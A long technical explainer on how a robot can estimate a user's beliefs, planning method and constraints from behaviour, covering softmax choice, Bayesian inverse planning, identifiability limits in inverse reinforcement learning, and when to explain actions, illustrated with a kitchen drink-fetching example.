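# Estimating how a user plans: building a model of a person's beliefs, planning method and constraints from behaviour, and using it to explain

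## What a user model contains and what it is for

A user model is an agent's estimate of how a particular person sees a situation and plans in it. The agent may be a household robot, a self-driving car or a program that recommends a course of action. It uses the model to predict what the person will do, so that it can help or keep out of the way. It also uses the model to predict which of its own actions the person will find strange, so that it can explain them. Research on user models draws on automated planning, robotics and the study of "theory of mind", the human capacity to attribute beliefs and desires to others.

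In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, a survey of robots that can account for their actions, Sakai and Nagai (2021) describe a user who asks a household robot for a cold carbonated drink and wants to know why it heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The robot could truthfully answer that it is fetching a drink from the pantry, that it will pour the drink into a cup and add ice, or that the user's younger brother drank the cold one this morning. It could also list every consideration behind its plan, but Sakai and Nagai point out that this would be far more than a user can take in. A user who believes there is a cold can in the refrigerator needs to hear about the brother, while one who knows the refrigerator is empty and wonders what use a warm drink is needs to hear about the ice. So the robot cannot choose well without some idea of how the user arrived at a different expectation.

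### Decision spaces, plans and policies

Planning researchers describe a situation by its states, the actions available in them and the cost of each action. A state lists whatever matters to the task, such as where a robot is, where the drinks are and whether the drink in the robot's hand is cold. An action turns one state into another. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) uses the standard form, in which an action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Pouring a drink over ice requires a drink in hand and some ice, and it makes the drink cold. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if it ends in a state that meets the goal, and optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost.

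A policy is more general than a plan. It gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, including states the plan never passes through. Sakai and Nagai use "plan" and "policy" interchangeably, because an agent with a model of the world can derive its plan by following its policy forward from the present state. The distinction matters mainly when something goes wrong. A plan to walk to the pantry, pour and add ice has no step for an empty ice tray, but a policy includes an action for that state.

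The decision space, written $\Pi$, is everything a planner takes into account: the states, the actions, where each action leads, what it costs, and the planner's beliefs, right or wrong, about the present situation. Suppose that fetching a cold can from the refrigerator takes one minute and getting a drink from the pantry takes three, one each for walking, pouring and adding ice. In the user's decision space, both plans work and the refrigerator is faster. In the robot's, the refrigerator holds no drinks, so only the pantry plan works. The user and the robot therefore disagree about which plan is best, even though neither has made a mistake in planning.

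Sakai and Nagai put the whole process into one line:

$$A : \Pi \times \tau \rightarrow \pi$$

A planning algorithm $A$ takes a decision space $\Pi$ and constraints $\tau$ and returns a policy $\pi$. In this account, the definition covers people as well as robots, which is a substantial assumption. The account also holds that nobody can directly observe a person's policy, not even that person. A user model is therefore meant to provide a readable approximation of the policy, which the literature calls an "interpretable policy".

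Separating the ingredients helps because the same trip to the pantry can puzzle users for different reasons. One user has a false belief about the refrigerator (a difference in $\Pi$), and the useful reply is that the brother drank the cold can. Another has all the facts but looks only one step ahead, sees a warm can at the end of the walk and dismisses the pantry (a difference in $A$). This user needs to hear that ice comes next. A third thinks the robot must stay out of the pantry because somebody is painting it (a difference in $\tau$), and needs to hear that the paint is dry.

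The boundary between $A$ and $\tau$ needs to be defined, since Sakai and Nagai describe $\tau$ only loosely, as an "index such as optimality or explainability". Limits on depth, memory and attention belong in the planning algorithm, even though they are constraints in the everyday sense, because they affect how a person searches for a plan and don't determine which plans the person would accept. Work in cognitive science supports this placement. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews the theory of resource rationality, which concerns the procedure a decision-maker should follow when thinking itself takes time and effort. In one study it describes, people chose among three snacks while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, and they looked longer at the snacks they valued more. The researchers could reproduce this pattern by making attention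 part of the decision procedure, treating each moment of looking as a noisy sample of a snack's value and the choice to look again as a decision in its own right.

A constraint, by contrast, such as a forbidden room or an action the person physically cannot perform, rules out plans no matter how long anyone thinks. Spelling out the plan is a rough way to tell a constraint from a limit on how far the user plans ahead. The user who stopped one step short will then see that the plan works, while the user who thinks the pantry is off limits will still object.

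### Whose model, and of whom

When two parties model each other, each symbol must show who holds the model and whom it is about. Sakai and Nagai use a superscript for the holder and a subscript for the party being modelled. A symbol with no subscript refers to the holder's own planning.

| Symbol | Holder | About | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Pi^R$ | robot | itself | the refrigerator has no cold drink |
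| $\Pi^U$ | user | themselves | the refrigerator has a cold drink |
| $\Pi_U^R$ | robot | user | the robot's guess that the user believes in the cold drink |
| $\Pi_R^U$ | user | robot | the user's guess at what the robot takes to be in the refrigerator |

The robot's user model therefore consists of $A_U^R$, $\Pi_U^R$ and $\tau_U^R$, together with the policy $\pi_U^R$ that they produce. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues order the indices differently, putting the holder in the subscript.

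What a user would do can differ from what the user expects the robot to do. For example, a user with a bad knee would never climb to the top shelf of the pantry, but may reasonably expect the robot to. Sakai and Nagai treat the two as the same by assuming that user and robot can perform the same task and have the same physical and computational abilities, so the user can predict the robot by asking "what would I do?". Where tasks or abilities differ, they keep the symbol $\pi_U^R$ but use it to mean the robot's estimate of the policy the user expects it to follow. They add in a footnote that this expected policy is harder to estimate.

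Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati distinguish two estimates by their use. The agent uses its estimate of the human's goals and abilities to help the human, and its estimate of what the human believes about the agent to meet or change the human's expectations. They also note that the human may expect a policy the agent cannot carry out.

The evidence is mixed on how far a user's own policy differs from the policy they expect of a machine. In a laboratory experiment, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) measured how strongly people project their own choices onto others. People's own choices correlated about as strongly with their predictions for generative AI as with their predictions for other people, and the ratio of the two correlations ranged from 0.63 to 1.24 across the decision problems. But people predicted the AI's choices much less accurately than other people's.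 These results suggest that a user's own policy is a sensible first guess at what they expect, even of a machine, but that the expectation will often be wrong. The experiment concerned generative AI, though, and a robot's body can also influence what people expect. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) compared three domestic robots and found that the more human-like a robot looked, the more people expected explanations that referred to mental capacities such as perception. A robot's appearance can therefore change the policy a user expects without changing the user's own policy.

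A user's expectations may also be less detailed than any plan. *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (Parekh, Bramblett and Bezzo, 2024) builds on findings that people predict one another by general type of behaviour, such as "staying in its lane", and presents a robot that estimates people's predictions of its behaviour at that level. The user in the kitchen probably expects the robot to go to the refrigerator and has no view on which side of the table it will pass.

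### When the robot should explain

A "why" question arises when the user's own policy differs from the one the user attributes to the robot. All of this happens inside the user's head, where the robot has no access, so Sakai and Nagai substitute a comparison that the robot can make. It should explain when

$$\pi^R \neq \pi_U^R,$$

that is, when its own plan differs from the one its user model predicts. The test is only as good as the user model. If the robot wrongly believes that the user knows about the brother, it will walk to the pantry in silence, and if it wrongly believes that the user does not know, it will volunteer old news.

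A robot that detects a difference between its plan and what the user expects can respond without talking. It can change its plan to match the expectation, though this makes the plan somewhat less efficient. It can also display its policy or, for an engineer who is debugging it, its algorithm. Sakai and Nagai focus on giving the user information that changes the user's decision space until the robot's plan makes sense in it. Planning researchers call this approach model reconciliation.

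Some direct evidence suggests that surprise is the right trigger for an explanation. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, gave 33 people written scenarios about a kitchen robot. In one, the user asks the robot to move cups from the table to the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first because it cannot open the door with its hands full. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). The sample was small and drawn from universities, and participants reacted to text and a still picture instead of a moving robot, but the effect is large.

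Wang and colleagues then built a very simple user model. For each action, the robot keeps a set of actions that the user expects next. If its next action is not in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. The model doesn't represent the user's beliefs, planning algorithm or constraints, so the robot can use it to decide when to explain, but not to work out which of its reasons the user lacks. This limitation matters because participants rated explanations that gave the key circumstances behind an action 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 1.53 for explanations that only restated the action.

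The inequality above also either holds or doesn't, whereas a user can be more or less surprised. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, measure surprise by how improbable the robot's actual plan and beliefs are under its estimate of the user's expectations. The measure is zero when the estimated user would have predicted both with certainty, and the robot chooses the statements that lower it most. To make this computable, they assume that the user's model of the robot has the same form as the robot's own model and differs only in its probabilities, which probably overstates how well most users understand the robot.

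### The place of the user model among the survey's requirements

Sakai and Nagai list four things a robot must do before it can explain itself:

1. Have a decision space whose states and actions make sense to a human.
2. Estimate the user's decision space, planning algorithm and constraints.
3. Work out which information would let the user follow the robot's plan.
4. Put that information into words or pictures.

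The user model is the second item, and the third depends on it because what a user lacks is a difference between two decision spaces. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, adopt the same list and specify that the policy the robot derives for the person should closely match the person's own.

In 2021, only four of the 25 methods in the survey's classification addressed the second requirement, and Sakai and Nagai concluded that no model yet performed well at estimating what goes on inside a person. They doubted that anyone could soon estimate everything together, because the size of the space a person considers, the information the person can see and outside influences all depend on one another. Researchers usually assume that user and robot share the planning algorithm and the constraints, and estimate only the decision space.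 Often they simplify the decision space too. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a related method paper, assumes that user and robot share the same states and differ only in where they expect actions to lead, although it allows for the possibility that a real questioner may well divide the world into different states.

Later work has studied beliefs, planning depth and constraints separately. For example, in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) use a language model to compare a user's question with a wheelchair-mounted robot's lists of objects and actions. A user who asks why the robot cannot grasp the "greenish cup" reveals a belief that the robot has seen one. The system looks for that single mismatch between the user's belief and the robot's lists, without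 building a full model of the user.

### From behaviour to an estimate

Ho and Griffiths distinguish forward models, which predict behaviour from beliefs and goals, from inverse models, which infer beliefs and goals from behaviour. The formula $A : \Pi \times \tau \rightarrow \pi$ is a forward model. A robot that infers a user's beliefs from their behaviour is running this model in reverse, a method researchers call inverse planning.

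One is the softmax choice rule, also called the Boltzmann model. People do not always take the best action, so the rule gives every action some probability and gives better actions exponentially more:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value to the person of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and carrying on from there, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a user is fetching their own drink and believes there is a cold can in the refrigerator. Value is minus the time taken in minutes, so the refrigerator has a value of −1 and the pantry −3. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of going to the refrigerator is $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{-3})$, or about 88%. With $\beta = 0$ it is 50%, and with $\beta = 3$ it is above 99%.

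*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) justifies the use of exponentials with an argument that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. Suppose the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values, whatever other actions are available. For any three actions, the ratio of the first to the second, times the ratio of the second to the third, must equal the ratio of the first to the third. The corresponding value differences add, so the function that turns differences into ratios must turn sums into products. The only increasing functions that do this are exponentials.

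The premise fails when options resemble each other. If a modeller lists two equally long ways of walking to the pantry as separate actions, the rule raises the pantry's total probability from 12% to 21%, although nothing about the user has changed. Pitis also offers the argument as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, so it is not evidence that people choose this way. Researchers use the rule to model people largely because it is simple and allows for mistakes.

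They also interpret $\beta$ differently. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) treats it as a measure of one individual's consistency. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns training AI systems on human preferences, varies it according to how trustworthy each judgement is likely to be. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, suggest that a low value can represent someone who cannot tell apart options of similar cost. The softmax rule is therefore a very crude description of the planning algorithm $A$, because it uses one number to represent carelessness, unreliable judgements and difficulty telling similar options apart.

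The other piece is Bayes' rule, which says how to revise the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after seeing an action $a$:

$$P(h \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(a \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Suppose the robot assigns 50% to each of two hypotheses: the user believes there is a cold can in the refrigerator, or the user knows there is none. The user gets up and walks towards the refrigerator. Under the false belief, the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$ gave this action a probability of 88%. A user who knows the truth would waste a minute there before taking the three-minute pantry route, for a total of four minutes instead of three, so the rule gives the action a probability of 27%. The probability of the false belief therefore rises to $0.88/(0.88+0.27)$, about 77%. The robot starts from this probability when it makes its next observation, as in the model of how people learn one another's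 values in *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025). If the phone rings before the user reaches the door, and the user afterwards sets off for the refrigerator again, the probability rises to 91%.

Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses on the list. If the user wants milk but the list doesn't include that possibility, the robot will still grow confident that the user believes there is a cold can in the refrigerator. Sreedharan and colleagues' 2021 paper addresses the same problem with the roles reversed, where a human watches a robot do something that fits none of the human's hypotheses about it. The paper adds a catch-all hypothesis that gives every possible behaviour the same small probability, so it becomes more probable whenever the specific hypotheses all predict badly. A robot that reasons about a user can do the same, though a trip to the refrigerator is so ordinary that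 it would hardly raise the catch-all's probability.

The answer also depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 3$, the first walk towards the refrigerator raises the probability of the false belief from 50% to 95%, but with $\beta = 0.25$ it raises it only to 59%. The robot observes neither $\beta$ nor the belief, so it has to infer both from the same few actions unless it assumes one of them.

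## Deciding what to assume, since behaviour alone does not settle it

Suppose the robot has watched the user fetch drinks for a month, and the user has gone to the refrigerator every time. Several user models fit this behaviour. The obvious one is that the user wants a cold drink and takes the fastest way to get one. But the user might also wrongly believe that the pantry is empty, or know that it is full but be unable to open its stiff door. They might go to the refrigerator out of habit, whether or not it is the best option. Even a perverse model fits, in which the user hates cold drinks and plans so badly that they always pick the worst action for their own goals.

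Observing more trips will not help a robot choose between "believes the pantry is empty" and "cannot open the pantry" if both make the trip certain. Bayes' rule shifts the odds between two hypotheses only when they give an observation different probabilities, so a robot that starts with 50% on each will still have 50% on each after a thousand trips. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not single out one answer. Misspecification is a separate problem, in which the robot's hypotheses all have the wrong form. For example, they might all include the assumption that the user knows what is in the pantry.

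Most of the theory on both problems comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each step a person might take, with higher numbers for steps they prefer. It includes both the value of the outcomes and the costs in the decision space, which are counted as negative.

### What stays hidden when the planning method is known

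Some ambiguity remains even if the robot knows exactly how the user plans. Under the softmax rule, the probabilities of two actions reveal only

$$\log\frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a' \mid s)} = \beta\,[Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')].$$

A user who picks the refrigerator 88% of the time and the pantry 12% has log-odds of about 2 for the refrigerator. That fits a two-minute difference with $\beta = 1$ or a one-minute difference with $\beta = 2$. We can't infer from these choices how much the user wants a drink at all. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, the policy depends only on differences between actions, so raising the value of every action in a state equally doesn't change the user's behaviour.

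When a user plans over several steps, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the standard result that behaviour fixes the reward only up to a "potential". A potential can assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$, and this adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks an outcome's value for each step it lies in the future. Along any route the intermediate terms cancel, so every route from the same starting point changes in value by the same amount and the user's choices stay the same.

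The robot also has to consider what the user believes and how patient they are. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy does not determine the reward, the discount factor and the person's beliefs about where actions lead, unless the modeller adds restrictions. A common restriction, "rational expectations", assumes that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. A robot that has to explain itself can hardly use this assumption, because it rules out what the robot is trying to detect, the user's false belief about the refrigerator. The modeller can instead fix the reward and infer the beliefs, but still has to restrict the form of those beliefs. The same paper gives the example of a player serving in a game, whose reward is plausibly 1 for winning and 0 otherwise.

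A person who learns from experience poses a similar difficulty. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and who misperceives some of the results. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell this user from an unbiased one whose options really succeed at different rates.

### Why a preference for simple answers does not help

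Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simpler one. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017; conference version 2018) argue that this method fails for inferring preferences from behaviour. They divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$ that turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes the planning algorithm $A$, the person's false beliefs, and anything else that separates what they want from what they do. The paper assumes that the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy, and so can already predict every action.

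Without further assumptions, any reward function $R$ fits a person's behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores $R$ and outputs the observed policy. An agent that tries to serve the person using behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

Simplicity ought to exclude such contrived answers. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and argue as follows:

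1. Take any planner and reward that together reproduce the policy. Running the planner on the reward yields the policy, so a program for the policy need be only slightly longer than a program for the pair.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into any of three degenerate pairs. One is a planner that ignores reward, paired with a reward of zero everywhere. Another is a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. The last reverses both signs, so that the person dislikes everything they do and always does what they dislike most.
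3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits.
4. Reversing the signs of the true planner and the true reward also takes very little code. The true pair therefore has a mirror image of nearly the same length, with exactly opposite preferences.
5. The true pair is probably much longer than the policy, because it also records which of the person's actions are mistakes, and how bad they are.

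The first four steps amount to a proof if the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that the extra lines are short in it. The condition is needed because anyone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. Step 5 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate wants from errors.

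The argument holds even if step 5 is wrong, because the true pair would then be about as short as the degenerate ones, and we still could not use simplicity to choose between them. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. A penalty for long running times does not affect the planner that ignores reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but allows mixtures, such as a person who ignores reward in half of all states and grabs it in the other half.

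### What can be added to behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless, because people often agree when they judge what others want and where they go wrong. To agree, people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". A robot can borrow some of these, such as the assumptions that people who ask for a drink want one and that they do not systematically choose the worst action available. These assumptions rule out the hypothesis that the user hates cold drinks. But such assumptions may be wrong for a particular person. Studies that Armstrong and Mindermann review found that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and individuals, and that even the order of questions can affect how people report their own values. The disagreement is probably small for an errand to the kitchen.

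Knowing the reward also helps. A user who asks for a cold drink has stated most of the goal, though not how long they would wait for a colder one. With the goal fixed, the robot can study how the user pursues it. But applying what it learns to other errands assumes that the user plans the same way there. The robot also cannot tell from the goal alone whether the user has a false belief about the pantry or is unable to open it.

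Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can distinguish between explanations that fit the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against a confident Bob and decides to stay in. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that she will lose. Her action is the same in both cases, though the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code would show which explanation was right, provided that a variable labelled "probability of winning" really represented that.

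Nobody can inspect a user's planning process directly, but eye movements and speech give some evidence of it. Speech is also behaviour, and a complete policy would include it, so interpreting it also requires assumptions. A robot that takes "the pantry's empty" as evidence of a belief assumes that the user is sincere and understands the question. That is a much weaker assumption than perfect planning, and it is usually safe in a kitchen.

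### Learning the planner from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a program could learn people's biases with only a few modest assumptions. They were concerned that a modeller who assumed the wrong bias could misjudge what a person wants. For example, a student who starts a paper a month early and still misses the deadline has probably underestimated the work. A program that instead attributes the lateness to a strong preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

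Their alternative was to train a neural network to imitate the person's planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and then tried two further assumptions:

- **Known rewards for some tasks.** The network first learns the planner from tasks where the reward is known. The program then holds the planner fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain behaviour in the other tasks.
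- **Nearly optimal planning.** No rewards are known. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner, and the program then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

They tested both on simulated people moving around random 14-by-14 grids, with rewards on seven squares. One type planned optimally, and five had biases. The myopic type saw only nearby rewards. The overconfident type underestimated the risk of slipping off course, and the underconfident type overestimated it. The last two types put too much weight on immediate rewards; one didn't foresee its own temptation, and the other planned around it. Each type also had a noisy version that chose by the softmax rule. The score was the share of the available reward that an optimal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward function.

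| Method | Six types without noise | Six noisy types | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimal planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assuming softmax choice | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, planner learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, planner learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assuming near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

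On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But a neural network only approximates planning, which reduced the reward recovered. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planning calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning.

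Their results support a narrower conclusion, that an exact planner is the better choice when its assumptions are roughly right. For the types without noise, learning did no better than assuming optimality, and switching from an exact planner to a network lost about nine points. For the noisy types, the exact planner did far worse than the learned ones because its assumption of near-optimal behaviour was badly wrong. These results come from simulations with thousands of demonstrations and biases that stayed the same across tasks, neither of which a household robot would have.

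Fitting the planner and the rewards together from scratch, without the near-optimal start, recovered only 2.6% of the available reward. Yet this version was the best at predicting actions on new grids with the same rewards and different walls. For the optimal type, it was right 72% of the time, against 64% for the next best method. The exact planner scored 98% on reward but predicted only 26% of actions. Many squares have several equally good actions, so even a perfect account of the reward would often miss. Accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence that a user model has found the reasons behind the behaviour.

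Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied many specific biases and found that a bias can even be informative if the modeller knows about it. In one of their examples, a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two prizes is larger, and so reveals nothing about the prizes, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. Viano and colleagues (2021) designed a method to tolerate errors about where actions lead. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that mistakes about which options a person had can be catastrophic. A robot that doesn't know the user cannot open the pantry makes this kind of mistake.

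### How much damage a slightly wrong model does

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the estimate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this question mathematically for the most common models of choice.

If the model is correct and the user follows the softmax rule, unlimited data reveals how the user ranks all possible policies in that environment. The data does not determine potentials, but they do not affect the ranking. If the user always acts optimally, the data generally reveals only which policies are best. For example, if this user never visits the pantry, we can infer that the refrigerator is better, but not whether the pantry is better than going without a drink.

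The effect of a modelling error depends on which part of the model is wrong. A wrong $\beta$ does not change the inferred ranking, but it can greatly change the robot's confidence about what the user believes. If the robot needs only the best policy, not the full ranking, the softmax model also works for any user who gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest, whereas the assumption of perfect optimality allows for no error.

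Errors in the discount factor are more serious. Suppose the refrigerator is faulty and the can inside is lukewarm, worth 5 to the user and one minute away. An iced drink from the pantry is worth 8 and takes three minutes. A user with a discount factor of 0.7 per minute values the can at $0.7 \times 5 = 3.5$ and the iced drink at $0.7^3 \times 8 \approx 2.7$, and goes to the refrigerator. A robot that assumes a factor of 0.9 would have expected the user to go to the pantry, so it attributes the choice to a weaker preference for ice rather than to impatience, and wrongly concludes that the iced drink is worth at most about 6.2.

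Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. For any two different discount factors, however close, some reward functions lead to an error of at least 0.5, provided that actions affect what happens next. This is because of potentials, which can add rewards that cancel under one discount factor but not under another. Suppose a user gains 90 points on entering the hall and loses 100 on leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9 these cancel, because $90 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0$, so the user behaves as they would without them. With a factor of 0.89 the hall is worth an extra point, and multiplying both numbers by a thousand makes it worth an extra thousand.

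The same holds for mistakes about dynamics, meaning where actions lead. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery floor, where someone who steps right is equally likely to end up directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function might give 1 point for each outcome, and another −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point per step on the slippery floor, so behaviour there cannot distinguish them. On a dry floor, where the person always moves directly right, the first function gives 1 point for the step and the second gives −1.

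These are worst cases, which assume stronger feelings about a hall than anyone has. Skalse and Abate show that some of these problems disappear if the modeller can restrict the possible rewards. For example, if the reward comes only at the moment of getting the drink, there are no gains and losses to offset each other. But the restriction has to be true of the user, and even then the model may still be sensitive to other errors. We also can't tell from the theorems how large the errors would be for ordinary people. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, a wrong model of bias could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

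The practical danger for a user model is wrongly assuming what the user believes. Suppose the refrigerator is empty and the robot assumes that the user knows this. If the user walks there anyway, the robot has to conclude that the user either wants to visit an empty refrigerator or plans very badly. Wherever the user could plausibly be mistaken about a fact, the robot should treat the user's belief about it as an unknown.

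### Which ambiguities matter for which purpose

A robot doesn't need to resolve every ambiguity. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that many methods ignore the problem without harm, because all the rewards that fit the data serve the method's purpose equally well. Difficulties appeared when researchers used an inferred reward in a new environment. Later work reduced the ambiguity by observing people in several environments or with several discount factors. A user model is also meant to supply reasons.

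| Rival user models | Predicting familiar trips | Predicting in new situations | Saying why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rewards that differ by a potential | no difference | matters if the discount factor changes | matters if the explanation cites how much the user values a step |
| The true pair or its mirror image | no difference | no difference if both signs stay reversed | matters |
| Wants a drink fast, or acts from habit | no difference | matters once the drinks move | matters |
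| Thinks the pantry is empty, or cannot open it | no difference | matters if somebody props the door open | matters |

To predict familiar trips, the robot could record what the user usually does. In a new situation, it needs to know which parts of its model of the user will stay the same. If someone props the pantry door open, a user who couldn't open it may start going there, but a user who thinks the pantry is empty will not.

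Explaining is the most demanding purpose because an explanation changes what the user believes, so the robot has to predict how the user would plan with information they have never had. Past trips may contain no example of that. In the last row of the table, the user's trips are the same whether they think the pantry is empty or know it has drinks but cannot open the door. A user who thinks it is empty will be puzzled when the robot goes there, and needs to hear that it contains drinks. A user who cannot open the door may expect the robot to fetch a drink, so the robot should say nothing.

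### A procedure for choosing assumptions

The following procedure applies these results to the kitchen:

1. **List the unknowns.** For the refrigerator trips, these are what the user believes is in each place, how they value coldness and time, how far ahead they plan, how reliably they choose, and what they cannot or must not do. Include an unknown even if the usual method would fix it silently, as rational expectations fixes beliefs.
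2. **Measure separately whatever can be measured.** The request supplies the goal, and a clock supplies the walking times. The robot can ask what the user thinks is in the pantry, or notice whether they have ever opened it. A user who has opened it easily is not unable to, though they may still strongly dislike doing so.
3. **Write down the remaining assumptions and vary them.** If the robot has assumed a discount factor of 0.9, it should repeat the calculation with 0.7 and 0.95. A conclusion that changes reflects the assumption more than the user.
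4. **Find rival models that fit about equally well, and work out what the robot would say under each.** Two models that differ only in how much the user enjoys a cold drink may both lead to "your brother drank the last cold one". The robot can then leave the difference unresolved.
5. **If the explanations differ, look for evidence that separates the rivals.** More of the same trips will not do it, so the robot needs a question or a task on which the models disagree. If it has no time for one, a short statement such as "there are drinks in the pantry" informs a user with the false belief and costs a user with the stiff door only a few seconds.

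## Estimating what the user believes about the situation

Bayesian inverse planning is the standard way to infer a user's beliefs from their actions. The robot assumes a fixed planning algorithm for the user, usually the softmax choice rule, and applies Bayes' rule to the beliefs and goals the user might have.

### The calculation step by step

The procedure in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) is simple enough to follow by hand:

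1. List every combination of a goal and a starting situation.
2. Give each combination a weight equal to its prior probability.
3. Plan from each combination to find how probable each next action would be.
4. When the person acts, multiply each weight by the probability that its combination gave to that action, and work out the new situation.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every further action. Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities.

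The paper assumes that the person knows the true situation, so each hypothesis about the situation is also a hypothesis about the person's belief. A robot that already knows the refrigerator is empty has to distinguish the real situation from the user's belief about it. It plans each hypothetical trip in the kitchen as the user imagines it, and keeps a separate record of the real kitchen.

Suppose the user gets up to fetch a drink, and the robot thinks the user is equally likely to believe it is in the refrigerator or in the pantry. At each step, the user values heading for the place where they believe the drink is 2 units more than heading for the other. With $\beta = 1$, a user who believes the drink is in the refrigerator steps towards the refrigerator with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 88%. A user who believes it is in the pantry steps towards the refrigerator with probability 12%.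 After seeing one such step, the robot raises its probability that the user believes the drink is in the refrigerator from 50% to 88%. A second step multiplies the weights by 0.88 and 0.12 again, which raises that probability to 98%.

After $n$ steps towards the refrigerator, the odds in favour of that belief are $e^{2\beta n}$ to 1:

| Assumed reliability | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
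| $\beta = 0.25$ | 62% | 73% | 82% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

Two steps with $\beta = 0.5$ are as much evidence as one step with $\beta = 1$, and a robot that sets $\beta$ too high will treat a little wandering as near-proof of a belief. It can estimate $\beta$ better from errands where it already knows what the user believes, such as fetching a plate from an open shelf. If two routes differ by 2 units, a user who takes the better one 88% of the time has a $\beta$ of about 1, and one who takes it 73% of the time has a $\beta$ of about 0.5. If the robot can't tell which value is right, it can include both in its list of hypotheses. With equal priors on the two values, two steps towards the refrigerator give the corresponding belief a probability of 94%.

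The odds also depend on how the robot divides the walk into steps. The softmax rule treats each step as a separate decision, so if the robot divides the same walk into ten steps and still counts a difference of 2 units for each, the odds reach nearly 500 million to one. The robot has to use smaller differences in value for shorter steps.

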